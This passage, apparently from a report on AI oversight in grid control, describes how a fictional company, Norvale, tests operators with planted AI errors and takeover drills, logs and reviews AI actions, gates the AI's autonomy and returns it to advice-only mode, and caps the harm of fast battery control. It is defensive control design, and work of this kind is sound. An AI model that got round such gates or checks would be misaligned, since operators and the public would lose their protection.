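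A tool could pass this test and still make serious errors. If it made one in 1 per cent of cases, it would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without any (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At 1,000 actions a year, that rate would mean about ten serious errors. The trial can rule out a tool that often makes serious errors, but Norvale still needs the gate for rare ones.

The idea of planting errors comes partly from airports. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how many airports measure how well baggage screeners detect threats by inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray pictures of real bags. Norvale plants errors only in its simulator, because an operator on the live grid might act on the planted advice.

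Each operator receives 10 planted errors a year among 200 sound recommendations. The tool recommends a harmful action in half of them and omits an overload in the other half. The test includes both because training in the cockpit experiments reduced only the first kind of error. It also counts how often operators reject sound advice, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

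An operator who catches 60 per cent of errors on average would have about a one-in-six chance of catching at least 8 out of 10. Norvale therefore applies the pass mark to all 150 planted errors together and uses individual results only for training. Even the combined result probably overstates how well operators will do in service, because people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and errors are likely to be rarer in service than in the test.

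Each operator has four takeover drills a year. In each drill, the tool fails without warning during a simulator session that the operator believes is about something else. It may stop, make a harmful switch, or do nothing while its screen looks normal. Norvale measures the takeover time from the failure rather than from when the operator notices it. It looks at the slow cases instead of the average, as the research on drivers suggests it should, and investigates every drill that takes longer than 15 minutes.

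Operators also work one shift in ten without the tool, to slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Norvale timed the operators before installing the tool, so it has the baseline that NIST says companies need. During these shifts, the tool keeps running but operators can't see its output, which gives engineers new cases in which it could not influence the operators. Operators work storm shifts without the tool in the simulator, where a slow response does no harm.

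### Records and reviewers

The log records the measurements, the options on the operator's screen, the action taken, every command the gate blocked, and the software version. CISA also advises recording the AI under its own identity, which lets investigators tell whether the tool or a person opened a breaker. For air traffic, Gaube and colleagues suggest also logging intermediate steps of the calculation so that experts can trace why a prediction was wrong.

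The shift supervisor reviews stopped and blocked actions the next morning. Each week, the engineer and senior operator replay these and 20 random actions that nobody objected to. They need the random sample because a lack of objections does not prove that anyone was watching. The compliance officer checks every three months that the reviews took place and led to changes. Norvale keeps the log for two years, longer than the six months EU law will require of companies that use high-risk systems.

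### Moving from advice to action and back

Norvale does not consider letting the tool act until it has given advice for a full year, including a winter. The tool must pass its second unseen trial, and the operators must pass the other three tests. Engineers must also have shown that the gate blocks forbidden commands and that the fallback works with the tool switched off. Norvale ignores the usage rate in this decision because a high rate may show only that operators accept the advice, as at Swissgrid.

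The company also counts every bad recommendation, including those that operators rejected. A year without accidents may reflect the operators' good judgement, and the controller will not have that protection.

BCS recommends starting with low-risk uses and considering the different states a plant can be in. Norvale first allows the tool to change battery output in calm weather. After three months without a serious error, the tool may also regroup three substations. It may act during storms only after it has handled simulated ones. When the software is updated, the tool goes back to advising until the new version has run in the simulator for four weeks without an incident. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar practice in air traffic, where changes often need several weeks of incident-free simulation.

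The gate returns the tool to advice automatically if:

- two predictions in one day differ from the measured loading by more than five percentage points;
- an action overloads another line;
- fewer than three operators are on duty.

Under the last condition, the tool can lose its permission to act even when the software is working well. It also loses permission if operators fail the takeover drills, because the permission depended on their ability to step in. Norvale restores the permission only after someone has found and corrected the cause.

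### When nobody can intervene in time

Suppose Norvale later wants an AI system to control batteries that stop a sudden fall in frequency. In the earlier example, the grid began to disconnect customers after 3.2 seconds, which is too little time for any operator to veto an action.

Power companies already have rules for automatic schemes that people can't supervise in real time. A remedial action scheme detects a particular problem on the grid and responds in a set way, for example by disconnecting a generator. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a standard by the North American reliability body NERC, places people before and after the action. It was not written for machine learning, but most of it could apply:

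1. Before the scheme goes into service, its owner describes what the scheme does and when. The regional coordinator has four months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule, and the owner must resolve any problems before the coordinator approves it.
2. Planners evaluate the scheme at least every five years.
3. After each operation, or failure to operate, the owner has 120 days to help establish whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it worked, and whether it did any harm. The parties can agree on a different deadline.
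4. If anyone finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it.
5. The owner tests the scheme every six years, or every twelve if its failure could not cause a wider collapse.

The most useful rule for AI requires planners to check that, unless a scheme is low-impact, the grid would stay stable and within its limits if a single faulty component triggered the scheme by mistake. They must also check that a single failure would not leave the grid unprotected when the scheme should operate.

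Norvale's grid can survive the sudden loss of its largest power station, which produces 800 megawatts. The company therefore lets the AI control only 400 megawatts of batteries, so that wrongly switching them from full output to full charging would cost the grid no more than the same 800 megawatts. But if the batteries began charging just after the power station failed, the shortfall would be 1,200 megawatts. A fixed rule in the battery equipment therefore prevents charging whenever frequency is low. With that rule, the worst the AI could do after such a failure is leave the batteries idle, and the grid can survive the failure without them.

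Machine learning fits the standard poorly in two ways. First, the owner has to describe what the scheme will do, but nobody can list every response of a learned model in advance, so the approval would have to rest mainly on the limits. Second, *Remedial Action Schemes* requires a new approval whenever the logic changes beyond the correction of an error. Because each review takes four months, Norvale could not retrain its model every month and would have to freeze it between approvals. Norvale would also review each response the next morning, since an AI that responds every day could repeat an error many times in 120 days.

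Critics could object that this is no longer human oversight. Nobody is watching when the batteries respond, and a review the next morning can't restore power to a hospital. Calling this oversight could create the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

People still set the AI's limits and can withdraw its permission, and Gaube and colleagues count such longer-term work as oversight. For systems of many interacting AI agents, they accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible and mention guardrails installed before use as anticipatory oversight. The same reasoning applies to a single system that acts too fast for people to oversee in real time.

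The objection is right that there is no real-time oversight here, and Norvale's documents should state this plainly. They should also assign responsibility for the limits to the engineers and managers who approved them, not to the operator on duty. As with Article 14, the reply holds only while the grid can survive the AI's worst response. If it can't, Norvale should use fixed-rule equipment.

### The two forms compared

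This table covers the overloaded-line tool, whose operators usually have time to intervene.

| Requirement | When the tool advises | When the tool acts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | An operator approves every action | The tool acts on batteries and approved substations; an operator decides the rest |
| Time | The operator completes a remedy in 10 minutes | The operator can veto a regrouping until minute 8, except above the load-dump rating |
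| Limits | The gate blocks all the tool's commands | The gate tests each command and caps how often the tool may switch |
| Screen | Three options, evidence for and against, and the last minute to choose each | Last and next action, reason, countdown, and remedies still available |
| Stopping | The operator ignores or closes the list | Any operator closes the gate without asking a manager |
| Fallback | Manual search and prepared cards | The same, plus a fixed-rule scheme and lower flows on the lines |
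| Staff on duty | Three, and a fourth before a storm | The same, with a new watcher every 30 minutes |
| Unseen trial | 300 cases before the tool may advise | Another 300, including the timing of each action |
| Planted errors | Harmful recommendations and missing overloads | The same, plus harmful actions during the countdown |
| Takeover drills | The list disappears or goes out of date | The tool stops, switches wrongly or does nothing |
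| Shifts without the tool | One in ten | One in ten, with simulated storms |
| Weekly review | Rejected advice and a sample of accepted advice | Stopped and blocked actions and a sample of unchallenged ones |
| Loss of permission | The compliance officer suspends the tool | The gate returns the tool to advice automatically, or an operator does |
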